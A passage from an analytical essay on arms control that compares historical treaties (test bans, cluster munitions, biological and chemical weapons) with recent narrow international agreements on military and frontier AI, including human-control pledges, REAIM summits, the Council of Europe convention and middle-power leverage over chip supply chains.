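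The table gives approximate numbers of tests. Published tallies differ slightly, mainly over how to count explosions set off together.

| | July 1945 to signature, August 1963 | After signature, to the end of 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 330 | 700 |
| Soviet Union | 220 | 495 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 |
| France | 8 | 200 |
| China | 0 | 45 |
| All states, including one Indian test | 580 | 1,465 |
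| Average per year | 32 | 44 |

On these figures, testing became more frequent after the ban. The comparison makes the treaty look slightly worse than it should, because the earlier average includes the late 1940s, when there were few bombs to test. There were nearly 180 tests in 1962 alone, and no later year came close. But the treaty clearly did not stop the development of new warheads. The three original parties moved their tests underground, while France and China, which did not sign, carried out several dozen more in the atmosphere.

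The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty worked very well as a health measure, which is why it could relieve the pressure for a broader ban. The underground tests it still allowed put little radioactive fallout into milk, and the protest movements shrank. President Kennedy also needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve the treaty. To win the military chiefs' support for it, the administration promised to maintain an active programme of underground tests.

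The negotiators had tried to prevent this by stating in the preamble that the parties sought to end all nuclear test explosions "for all time" and were determined to go on negotiating. But they set no date, and 33 years passed before states had a comprehensive text to vote on in New York.

Reduced public pressure explains only part of that delay. Even at its height, between 1958 and 1963, public pressure had not settled the dispute over inspections. The three governments resumed talks from 1977 to 1980 and made real progress without a mass movement behind them, until relations between Washington and Moscow collapsed. The 1963 treaty's amendment rule was also an obstacle, because any change needs the approval of a majority of the parties, including all three original ones. At a conference in January 1991, many members wanted to convert the treaty into a complete ban. The United States and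 Britain opposed this, and either could have blocked it alone.

For a complete test ban in 1963, the difference between seven inspections and three looks small enough to compromise on, and some people involved later thought their governments had missed a chance. Only three states had to cooperate, and Scharre and Lamberth argue that arms control is more feasible when fewer states have to. However, the sides had also failed to agree on how large an area inspectors could search or what they could do there. A complete ban would then have had to pass the Senate, where even the partial ban needed that promise to the military. The partial ban passed by 80 votes to 19, so a more ambitious treaty could have lost some votes and still passed, but a complete ban would also have lost the chiefs' support.

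A complete ban was probably out of reach that summer. It is harder to say whether one would have been possible by around 1970 if fallout had continued to frighten people. Keeping up pressure that way would have been cruel, because negotiators who refuse a partial agreement to keep the public angry are asking people to go on suffering a harm that could already have ended, in return for a chance of something better.

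### The cluster munitions protocol that fifty states refused

In 2011, supporters of a strong agreement had a chance to block a weak one. Three years after states adopted the cluster munition ban in Dublin, the CCW's review conference considered its own draft protocol. The draft prohibited cluster munitions made before 1980. States could keep newer ones if each submunition had at least one safeguard, such as a self-destruct mechanism. They could delay giving up those without one for up to twelve years.

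Requiring only one safeguard is a low standard compared with the Dublin treaty's five conditions. It would have allowed even the Israeli bomblet that failed so often in Lebanon, because that bomblet had a self-destruct fuze.

On the last day, 25 November, Costa Rica read a statement on behalf of 50 states saying that there was no consensus on the text, and the conference dropped the draft. Many of these governments were using the same CCW veto they had complained about for years.

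Their main objection was that the protocol would imply permission to use newer cluster munitions. The United States, Russia and China had not joined the Dublin treaty, so they were already free to use these weapons. The draft would have given them no new legal right, but a government that used the weapons could have answered critics by saying that it complied with the United Nations treaty on the subject. States still deciding whether to join the Dublin treaty would also have had an easier alternative. The Red Cross added that states had never adopted a humanitarian treaty that gave weaker protection against a weapon than a treaty already in force.

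Governments have used the definition in the protocol on incendiary weapons in this way. In 2009 the US Defense Department told a senator that white phosphorus "is not an 'incendiary weapon' as defined in Protocol III". Israel has never joined the protocol, but it argued the same year that the protocol did not cover white phosphorus used as a smokescreen.

The argument from silence is legally weak. Many treaties on war contain a version of the Martens clause, first written in 1899, under which custom, "the principles of humanity" and the public conscience still protect people where no specific treaty applies. Docherty uses the clause to argue for stricter law on white phosphorus munitions, and also considers airbursting them over populated areas already illegal because it is indiscriminate. But at a press conference, a spokesman usually needs only to point to a definition and say that the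 weapon is not in it.

Supporters of the 2011 draft argued for accepting it because of the number of weapons it would cover. The United States said the draft would immediately have prohibited more than 2 million of its own cluster munitions, containing over 100 million submunitions. Supporters also argued that the states outside the Dublin treaty held 85 to 90 per cent of the world's stocks. By comparison, members of the Dublin treaty have destroyed 179 million submunitions in total.

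Those members already had a broader agreement in force and gained nothing from the draft. There was no sign of a broader agreement that would bind the weapon's main owners, so the fifty states were choosing between a weak rule and no rule for those owners.

The choice looks worse now than it did in 2011. None of the largest owners of cluster munitions has joined the Dublin treaty since. In 2008 the United States announced a national policy to stop using cluster munitions with high failure rates after 2018, but it dropped the deadline in 2017. A treaty obligation would have been harder to drop, though a government can also withdraw from a protocol, and the Senate might never have approved this one. The protocol also mostly covered munitions that armies considered obsolete. But old stocks can still do damage when a war makes ammunition scarce, as US transfers to Ukraine have shown.

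However, nobody can know how many states would have chosen the protocol's weaker standard over the Dublin treaty's stronger one. The treaty had 66 members at the time and has 112 today. If even a few of the later members had decided that the protocol let them keep their newer weapons, it would have done some of the harm its opponents predicted. The evidence suggests that the fifty states were right that the draft would be used as an excuse, but they had less reason to be sure that this harm would have outweighed the benefit of restricting 100 million submunitions.

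### Splitting biological weapons from chemical weapons

In the hardest case, a narrow first agreement seems to have both led to a broader result and frozen. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but did not stop states from making them. When governments took up the production of these weapons in the 1960s, they first had to decide whether to deal with the two kinds together.

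In 1968 Britain proposed separating biological from chemical weapons and starting with a ban on biological ones, mainly because states would accept that more readily. No major army depended on germs, which act slowly, spread unpredictably and may infect the side that releases them. The superpowers had large stocks of chemical weapons and regarded them as a deterrent, so a chemical ban would need inspections of the chemical industry, which might take many years to negotiate. In November 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which made the British proposal look even easier to achieve.

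The Soviet Union, its allies and a number of non-aligned countries objected to separating the two kinds of weapon. They argued that the law had treated them together since 1925 and that dividing them might weaken the older protocol. They also argued that a ban on one would suggest that the other was acceptable, and that states that owned chemical weapons would have less reason to bargain over the difficult part once the easy part was settled.

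In March 1971 the Soviet Union gave way and proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. To reassure critics, its drafters called it "a first possible step" towards a ban on chemical weapons, and in Article IX the members promised to "continue negotiations in good faith" on such a ban. Like the preamble of the Partial Test Ban, the article set no deadline.

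The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993, almost 21 years later. In the meantime, Iraq used poison gas on a large scale against Iran and killed thousands of Kurdish civilians with it at Halabja in 1988. The United States, which had stopped making chemical weapons in 1969, started again in 1987. Article IX kept the subject on the diplomatic agenda, but the shock of Iraq's attacks and the end of the Cold War probably did more to get the treaty finished.

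The critics were right about the delay, but they did not foresee that chemical weapons, which were left for later, would get the better treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention has 193 members and its own inspectors, who carry out routine visits and can also investigate allegations. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, contrast this with the biological treaty, which has no formal inspection or verification process. Its members rely on voluntary exchanges of information and consultation about suspected violations. The Soviet Union secretly ran a biological weapons programme while it was a member, which defectors later revealed.

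Members tried to close the gap by negotiating a verification protocol from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Wasil and colleagues attribute the rejection to concern that inspectors might see proprietary information in drug companies' laboratories.

In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed a treaty covering both chemical and biological weapons, but its draft left each government to police itself, and the United States would not give up chemical weapons on those terms. If it had, the result would probably have been an unverified ban on both. Governments that disliked inspections could then have argued in the 1980s that a chemical treaty already existed and no new one was needed. Negotiating the two bans separately may have made chemical inspections possible, because it left chemical weapons open for negotiation until the superpowers were willing to let inspectors in.

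If this is right, lock-in affected the weapon that states regulated first. Governments concluded the biological weapons treaty easily in 1972 because they placed little value on the weapons, and for the same reason they did not insist on checks on compliance. When they later began to worry about cheating, they had to add inspections to a finished treaty whose members already had the credit for joining.

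A simpler explanation is that germs are harder to inspect than gas. An army needs tonnes of a chemical agent to fight with it, but it can grow a biological one from a tiny sample, in equipment that also makes vaccines. Even if states had waited until 1993 to ban biological weapons, inspectors might have been no better at finding a secret programme. Both explanations fit what happened, and there is only one biological treaty to test them on.

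A few smaller improvements might have been possible in 1972. Britain's original draft would have let the UN secretary-general investigate complaints that a state had used biological weapons. Under the final text, a member that suspects a violation may complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto any investigation of itself. A fuller system of inspections on Soviet territory was unrealistic in those years, whichever weapons the treaty covered.

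### How many agreements have no oversight

The biological treaty is one of many agreements without inspectors. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues used a database at Uppsala University to sort 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how members check on each other. In the strongest group, an independent body verifies compliance. In the next, states report on themselves, and in a weaker one they can only consult. The largest group, nearly 40 per cent of the agreements, has no oversight.

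They also counted 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s. One of those two, the New START treaty on American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The figures come from a two-day research event and are best taken as a rough guide. A heading in the analysis misstates the 40 per cent of agreements as 40 per cent of all regulated weapons, which is a much larger claim. The count also gives a minor regional accord the same weight as the Chemical Weapons Convention. Most importantly, it does not track agreements over time. Measuring freezing would require knowing how many agreements began without oversight and acquired it later, and how many of the rest ever needed it. Wan and colleagues call the absence of oversight a political choice, which it often is, but states may also omit inspections because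 violations would be obvious without them.

If states agree to inspections mainly in periods when rivals are willing to open their facilities, a treaty written outside such a period has to go without inspections until the next one. In the count by decade, the 1990s were by far the best such period on record, yet members of the biological treaty spent the second half of that decade trying to add verification and failed. It is therefore hard to blame their failure only on the political climate. The remaining explanations are that biology is hard to inspect or that a finished treaty is hard to reopen.

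## Narrow agreements on AI so far

States have made several limited agreements on AI, most of them about military uses. The oldest dates from 2022, so it is too early to know whether any will stay unchanged for decades, as the protocol on incendiary weapons has. But some have already led to further meetings, votes and texts, which give early evidence about whether they will grow.

### Human control over nuclear weapons

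On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting, but they signed no document and set up no way to check compliance. The agreement was still unusual, because China had suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States that July.

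In 2022, the United States joined Britain and France in declaring that people would remain in control of, and involved in, "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. This went further than the later Lima pledge, which does not mention the information on which a leader bases that decision.

Suppose an AI system analyses satellite data and reports that a missile attack is almost certainly under way. A president with ten minutes to decide trusts the report and orders a counter-attack. The order would satisfy the Lima pledge because a person made the decision, even if nobody had checked the warning. The 2022 wording would have required somebody to take part in assessing the warning.

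In December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a broader text, resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*. In it, the Assembly demands human control and oversight of nuclear "command, control and communications systems". These systems warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. One of the Assembly's stated concerns is that AI could leave people less time to respond.

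| Text | What people must control | Form | Support from nuclear powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and executing a decision on use | Joint statement of policy | Three |
| United States and China, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Statements after a summit | Two |
| General Assembly, 2025 | The whole command system, including any AI in it | Non-binding resolution | None of the five recognised powers voted for it |

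The resolution passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. Mennesson and Harjani (2026), in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*, point out that all the nuclear-weapon states abstained or voted against it. These states include China, the United States, France and Britain, even though the resolution's preamble takes note of promises made by all four.

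The votes alone do not show why states opposed the resolution. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* treats the American vote as part of a wider resistance to international controls on AI. But a government that intended to keep people in charge of its missiles might still object to an Assembly "demand" about the inner workings of its nuclear forces. Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026) argues that rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states limit what the resolution can achieve.

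The resolution urges nuclear-weapon states to publish doctrines affirming that AI systems will not start a nuclear attack by themselves, and to tell other states voluntarily how they ensure this. It also puts the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026.

On 4 December 2026, members of the treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons ended a conference in New York with another call to keep those weapons under human control. Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026) reports that 75 countries backed the call and that the nuclear powers did not attend.

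Later texts have therefore repeated the Lima pledge and widened its scope, but they have not made it more demanding, and the states that have the weapons have not joined them. The stronger 2022 statement remained on record, so the Lima pledge's main contribution was to bring in China.

The agreement probably also required little change from either government, since there is no sign that either planned to let a machine decide on a nuclear strike. It might have changed more in Russia, which inherited a Soviet system meant to make retaliation possible after the country's leaders had been killed, but Russia was not part of the agreement.

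### The United States and China in 2026

Chinese and American officials held their first formal meeting on the risks of AI in Geneva in May 2024, but there was no second round before Biden left office. Two years after the Geneva meeting, during Donald Trump's visit to China, the governments agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At that stage, the agreement mostly revived talks that had lapsed.

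They added to it in September, when Xi visited Washington. *‘Under human control’* (Business Times, 2026) describes Xi urging safeguards at the White House while Trump resisted curbs on the technology. The two-day summit ended without a formal agreement on AI (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but immediately afterwards each government published a list of results that included an AI dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents.

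ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' versions, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where China wrote "AI". In both, the purpose of the dialogue is "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Neither government promised to refrain from anything, so the agreement has almost no depth.

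A communication channel can still be useful without rules of conduct. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN report about a near miss earlier that year. An American intelligence analyst had used a chatbot to examine a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East, and the resulting report wrongly said that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. American forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and had the operation stopped.

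CNN published the story on 18 September, and senior officials from the two countries met in New York two days later. Huxiu suggests that the incident prompted the channel, but neither government has linked the two. The timing is weak evidence of a link, because the governments had been planning an AI dialogue since May. The case also shows that a channel for AI incidents helps only if somebody realises that AI is the cause. The Americans acting on that report thought it was ordinary intelligence.

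The governments had also left the main practical questions open. According to Huxiu, they had not agreed in September on who decides that an incident is serious enough to report, whether each side may set its own threshold, how quickly the other side must answer, or whether it must answer at all. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Kelly and colleagues say in their title that Washington and Beijing "need a habit of talking" before a crisis comes.

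**The pledge in Shenzhen.** Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. On 20 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report that Bessent ranked this among the main achievements of Trump's trip.

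Taken literally, this is the broadest commitment the two countries have made on military AI. The Lima pledge covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, whereas *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (The News International, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying "any military decisions". If that included the choice of each target, it would rule out most autonomous weapons.

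The United States cannot have meant that. On the day Bessent spoke, American diplomats in Geneva were opposing a treaty on autonomous weapons, in talks that ended with no firm commitment to restrict them, according to Channel NewsAsia's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both positions fit a much weaker reading, in which an officer who switches on a drone and sends it to an area is "involved" in what follows, even if software chooses every target.

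The pledge is even weaker in form. Voice of America did not find it in any written statement released after the talks, and neither side has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). So far, outsiders know of it through Bessent, an American minister who does not run the armed forces. China said, in an account quoted by the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, that AI should remain "always under human control". This is compatible with Bessent's version but does not mention military decisions.

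It is too early to say whether the Shenzhen pledge builds on Lima. If the governments put it in writing and specified which decisions it covers, a narrow promise about nuclear weapons would have led to a wider one within about two years. Without a text, it would be hard to show that a later administration had broken the pledge. The communication channel is the more solid result of 2026, because both governments announced it in nearly the same words and outsiders can eventually check whether it exists.

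### The declaration and summits on military AI

The United States also tried to set norms with a larger group. In February 2023 it published a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI and autonomy, and that November it released a revised version with the first endorsements. Governments that endorse it say their armed forces should take precautions, including legal reviews, training for the people who use AI, and testing throughout a system's life. They also say that senior officials should oversee the applications with the gravest consequences, and that operators should be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

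The February version also repeated the 2022 promise about human control of nuclear weapons, but the November version left it out. The change may have made the text easier for some governments to endorse, but it removed the most specific limit in the declaration. The remaining text resembled existing American policy, so the United States did not have to change much.

By late 2024, 58 countries had endorsed the declaration, but China and Russia had not. Endorsing states also pledged to keep discussing the subject and to encourage others to join. They met near Washington in March 2024 and formed working groups, but they have not turned the declaration into a treaty or assigned anyone to check whether armies follow it.

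In 2023, the Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, known as REAIM. Each summit ended with a non-binding text that governments could endorse.

| Summit | Governments endorsing at the time | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 attending | No | No |

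Participation was steady at first, then fell by nearly half, and each of the last two texts lost the support of one of the two leading AI powers. The texts also became more detailed, from a general call to action in The Hague to a "blueprint" in Seoul and a list of principles in A Coruña. All three are voluntary, so a longer list of principles would not have bound anyone, and the usual trade of participation for depth does not seem to explain the decline. Delegates in Spain told Reuters that strained relations between the United States and its European allies had made some governments reluctant to sign joint statements.

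The American position also changed at the United Nations. The Netherlands and South Korea took the subject to the General Assembly in 2024 with a resolution asking the secretary-general to collect governments' views. Their second resolution, in December 2025, had 66 more sponsors and passed by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions, according to the United Nations record. The United States, Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted against it. The American delegation warned of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control" over the technology, according to the Arms Control Association.

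The American objection was out of proportion to the text. The resolution's main practical decision was to hold three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). But the vote shows how quickly a founder can lose interest. In 2023 the United States was recruiting other countries for its own declaration on military AI, and two years later it opposed talks on the same subject.

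The 167 votes are not directly comparable to the 35 endorsements in Spain, because a vote for further talks commits a government to less. Many governments also have little to say on the subject yet. Bruun and colleagues report that 31 member states sent the secretary-general their views on military AI in general, compared with 73 on autonomous weapons the year before.

These efforts are therefore discussed more widely but have not become stronger. There is some evidence of momentum. REAIM gave the later UN talks two experienced sponsors, and the 2023 summit set up an independent commission, which published its recommendations in September 2025. However, the secretary-general's report records a worry that initiatives outside the UN could fragment the work and undermine more inclusive efforts.

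It is harder to show that the American declaration displaced a treaty. The United States has since preferred voluntary norms to binding rules on autonomous weapons, and the declaration's voluntary precautions suit that position. But the United States also opposed such a treaty before 2023, so the declaration seems more likely to have resulted from that opposition than to have caused it.

One small institution has kept the support of all the main powers. In the summer of 2026 the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, opened a permanent centre on AI, peace and security. According to ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026), the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France all helped pay for it. In October the centre launched a forum on military AI and began work on voluntary guidelines for companies. Its head, Robin Geiss, was vague about what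 the forum would do. All five powers probably contributed because they could fund research without accepting any limits.

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, took a very different approach. Its convention on AI and human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding and applies to AI in general rather than to one use. States outside Europe can join, and several helped to write it, including the United States, Canada and Japan.

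Members must make sure that AI systems respect principles such as privacy, equality and transparency. They must assess the risks those systems create and give people a way to complain if an AI system has seriously affected their rights. The convention does not ban any uses of AI, but members must consider whether some need a moratorium or a ban.

The convention is in some ways narrower than it looks, because its rules for a technology depend on who uses it. The table shows how those rules apply to a single face-recognition system.

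| User of the system | What the convention requires |
|---|---|
| City police, in ordinary law enforcement | The government must apply the convention |
| A chain of shops | The government must address the risks, but may choose how |
| An intelligence agency protecting national security | The government need not apply the convention |
| An army, for national defence | Nothing, because defence is outside the convention |

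The rule on private companies was a compromise. An early draft covered both public and private bodies, but the United States and some other participants wanted to limit the duties to the public sector. Under the final text, a government declares whether it will apply the convention's principles to companies directly or address the risks through "other appropriate measures". Two members could therefore regulate the same company very differently and both comply.

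Research and development is also mostly excluded until a system is available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights. This matters for the most capable models because a company may train and use one internally for months before releasing it.

In the year after the convention opened for signature, more than a dozen states and the European Union signed it, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and Switzerland. None of the signatories ratified it in that time. Signing shows an intention to join, but the duties begin only with ratification. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe.

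Negotiators weakened the rules on companies partly to keep the United States in. The Biden administration signed, but its successor has rejected even mild forms of international AI governance. If the United States never ratifies, the other members will have accepted a weaker text in return for very little. Supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty run the same risk when they concede wording to Russia in Geneva.

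The convention has better provisions for follow-up than any of the political texts. Once it is in force, a conference of its members will meet regularly, and governments must report to it on what they have done. But an amendment takes effect only after every member has accepted it, so one government could block a change, as in the CCW. Members that wanted to go further could negotiate an additional protocol among themselves.

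It is too early to judge whether the convention will lead to more, because the practice that matters begins after ratification. Even if it does well, its exclusions could cause a problem. The UN separates military and non-military AI in the same way. Bruun and colleagues note that its new scientific panel on AI and its Global Dialogue on AI Governance deal only with non-military uses. But the same general-purpose model can draft a benefits letter and analyse military targets. If each forum regulates only one kind of use, none will cover everything such a model does.

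### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

In September 2025, more than 200 public figures, including ten Nobel laureates, called on governments to agree on international "red lines" for AI, meaning things that AI systems must never do or be used for. They asked for an agreement by the end of 2026 that would be "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". The journalist and Nobel peace laureate Maria Ressa announced the appeal at the UN General Assembly.

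The signatories left governments to set the exact lines but offered examples, including bans on lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, AI control of nuclear weapons, and systems that copy themselves without human permission. The proposal was thus a set of narrow prohibitions that states could in principle have adopted separately.

With less than four weeks left, governments have not reached such an agreement. Global Issues' *From AI to 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for worldwide controls on AI when the UN's Global Dialogue held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that on 24 November he was still asking the Security Council for "common baselines for frontier AI systems" and common ways to evaluate and verify risks, so states were probably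 not close to settling those baselines.

The UN bodies that might have taken up the appeal have no mandate to do so. The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue for governments to exchange experience and discuss cooperation, and the scientific panel's reports will not prescribe policy. States set up both bodies without a vote in August 2025. Even that level of agreement has since become harder to reach. On 25 November 2026 a UN committee approved a draft resolution on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI by only 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). The United States and the European Union both objected. The draft had a different purpose from the 2025 decision, so comparing the two is not a clean measure of falling support, but the European objection suggests that American hostility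 is only part of the difficulty.

The scientists, former politicians and campaigners behind the red lines call could ask for an agreement by a deadline, but they had no power to convene a negotiation. Lloyd Axworthy, by contrast, could set a date for the landmine ban in 1996 because Canada was prepared to hold the signing ceremony. The missed red lines deadline is therefore weak evidence about whether a determined group of governments could have met it.

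Governments have made partial progress on some of the suggested lines, mostly outside any common framework. The United States and China made their promise about nuclear decisions before the appeal appeared. On autonomous weapons, the CCW's parties have postponed the question of a binding text until 2028. Several proposed treaties would cover the most capable models, but no government has yet invited others to negotiate the prohibitions the appeal asked for.

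## Whether an AI agreement can work without the leading AI states

A government that invited others to negotiate narrow prohibitions on AI would have to decide whether to go ahead without the United States and China. The mine ban went ahead although neither country joined. But it is a doubtful guide to frontier AI models, because landmines and AI models differ in who has them, whom they harm, what a member loses if its rivals don't join, and how much outsiders can observe.

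| | Anti-personnel mines | Autonomous weapons | Frontier AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the technology | Almost any army, and armed groups that make their own | A growing number of armies, which can add the function to existing weapons | Mostly companies in the United States and China |
| Who suffers the harm | People who live where the mines lie | Whoever the owner attacks | Depends on the use; in the worst cases, people everywhere |
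| What a member gives up if rivals stay out | A cheap defence against invasion | Possibly a large advantage in battle | Its lead, if it has one; otherwise very little |
| Whether outsiders can see compliance | Fairly well, because mines and wounds remain | Poorly | Large training runs, yes; research, hardly |

A mine injures people where it is laid, so a ban among willing states can reduce casualties on members' land even if no great power joins, provided that nobody invades. When Oman finished clearing its mines in 2025, people there became safer regardless of how many mines other countries still stockpiled. A government that stops its army from mining its own borderlands also protects its own farmers.

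A state that gives up autonomous weapons mainly protects the people it might have attacked. Its own population becomes safer only if likely enemies accept the same limits. If they refuse, its soldiers may have to fight machines that react faster than they can, and the fear that led five states to leave the mine ban would probably be stronger than it was for landmines.

With frontier models, the willing states may have almost nothing to give up. If 150 governments promised never to train a model above a certain size, few of them could have trained one anyway, and American and Chinese companies would continue to do so. Criminals could still use the resulting models to attack a hospital's computers in any of the 150 countries. Letting the most willing states start alone has the same difficulty, because it assumes that these states cause part of the problem and can reduce their own share.

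The states that could make a difference have the most to lose by acting alone. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused by itself, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, it might be a couple of years before anyone else caught up. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work on superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task.

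Many harms from AI don't depend on who trains the strongest models. If police arrest the wrong person because of faulty face recognition, their own government can change the rules they work under. A treaty on such uses could protect people in its member states, much as the mine ban does.

### What outsiders can see of frontier training

Frontier training is easier to observe than a drone's choice of target. Scher and colleagues note that a single H100, a widely used AI chip made by Nvidia, draws about as much power as an average American home. A site with more than 10,000 of them typically has electrical substations and gives off heat that satellites can detect, and inspectors inside would recognize it immediately.

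Smaller sites are harder to find but also slower. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and they calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach that limit. They cite a historical trend in which the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. The third column of the table projects that trend forward for three years.

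| H100 chips | Time to reach the limit | Time to match that ability after three more years of progress | Visible to satellites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 1 hour | Yes |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 10 hours | Sometimes |
| 100 | 117 days | 4 days | No |
| 16 | 2 years | 27 days | No |

Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Breaking the limit with them would take two years now, but would eventually take less than a month if training methods kept improving at the same rate. Monitoring data centres would therefore lose its value unless members also restricted research into better training methods, which satellites cannot detect.

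Even with perfect monitoring, middle powers (countries with sizeable economies that lead in neither military power nor AI) could not close a data centre in Texas without some leverage over the people who run it.

### What middle powers control

Other states have several things that the leading AI developers need. Nvidia and other American companies design most AI chips, but MIRI points out that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of them, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. Two Korean companies and one American company dominate the market for the fast memory the chips require. Japan leads in ultra-pure materials. According to Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica*, the chip supply chain has more than 50 points at which one region holds over 65 per cent of the world market.

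Allies also have influence as customers. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) argues that the United States cannot match China's scale by itself and needs its allies' demand and production. Rhodium Group wants the allies to pool these with Washington, but a country that needs its allies' markets also has to listen to them. Some of the physical infrastructure for American AI is also abroad. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) mentions a data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi for the American-led Stargate project.

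The table sets out what an agreement among middle powers might do with each of these, and what it would miss.

| What they control | What members could require | What would escape |
|---|---|---|
| Access to their markets | Outside tests before sale; reports of serious incidents | Models that a company uses only internally |
| Government purchasing | The same for anything ministries and armies buy | Private sales |
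| Data centre sites | Registration of chips; notice of large training runs | Training in the United States or China |
| Parts of the chip supply chain | Conditions on future machines, memory and materials | Chips already installed |

Market access looks like the most useful form of leverage. If the European Union, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada agreed to bar sales of any highly capable model until an outside body had tested whether it helped people build biological weapons, an American developer would probably accept the test because it wants the customers. Keeping a separate, untested version for everyone else would cost money, so users in other countries might get the tested one too. In *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, Villalobos and Maas suggest tying market access to such standards, and note that strict rules in one large market have often spread beyond it. A common rule is also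 harder to resist than a national one, since a company can more easily withhold a model from Denmark than from five large economies.

An agreement regulating AI sales would be a real achievement and would not need US permission. Outsiders could also gain something by complying, an incentive the mine ban lacks. But a developer could still train a dangerous model, use it to speed up its own research and supply it to the US armed forces without offering it to any foreign customer.

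Countries that control parts of the chip supply chain could in principle restrict AI training itself, but only slowly, because companies would still have their old chips. As *Challenges to Chokepoints* observes, nobody has shown that middle powers can use this leverage against a leading state. In the best-known case, a Dutch chokepoint served American policy towards China, when the United States negotiated with the Netherlands between 2022 and 2024 to restrict ASML's exports. The United States is also organising countries along the chain through its own supply-chain initiative, which had extended to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates by mid-January, according to BISI's *US-Led Tech Supply Chain Alignment ‘Pax Silica’* (2026).

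Middle powers also need the AI systems they would be threatening to do without. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025), if they adopt American or Chinese systems, the supplier can later restrict the service or hold back its best models, but if they don't, they may fall behind economically and militarily. The *Blueprint* argues that they could challenge the leaders by combining their resources. In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace concluded that a joint project to build frontier models is promising but probably won't happen. If it did, its members would have frontier AI development of their own to restrain, but they would also add a competitor to the race.

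*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a coalition that would use several kinds of leverage against the leading AI states at once. Members would ban exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of their AI services. They would respond to dangerous research with escalating penalties, up to complete economic isolation, and in extreme cases would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack. The treaty would take effect once its members had a fifth of the world's economy and a fifth of its population. On rough current figures, the European Union and India together would be enough.

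The threshold is sensible because no government would have to confront a superpower before others had committed. The penalties seem less likely to work. Trade restrictions helped get Belize, Honduras and Panama to comply with tuna fishing rules, but those countries had far less power to retaliate than a superpower has. Heavy sanctions did not stop even North Korea from building nuclear weapons. Washington could also threaten coalition members one at a time with tariffs or loss of access to American AI models, and reward the first to leave. Even by the proposal's own account, isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, which is when the coalition would need it most.

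### Which states have to start

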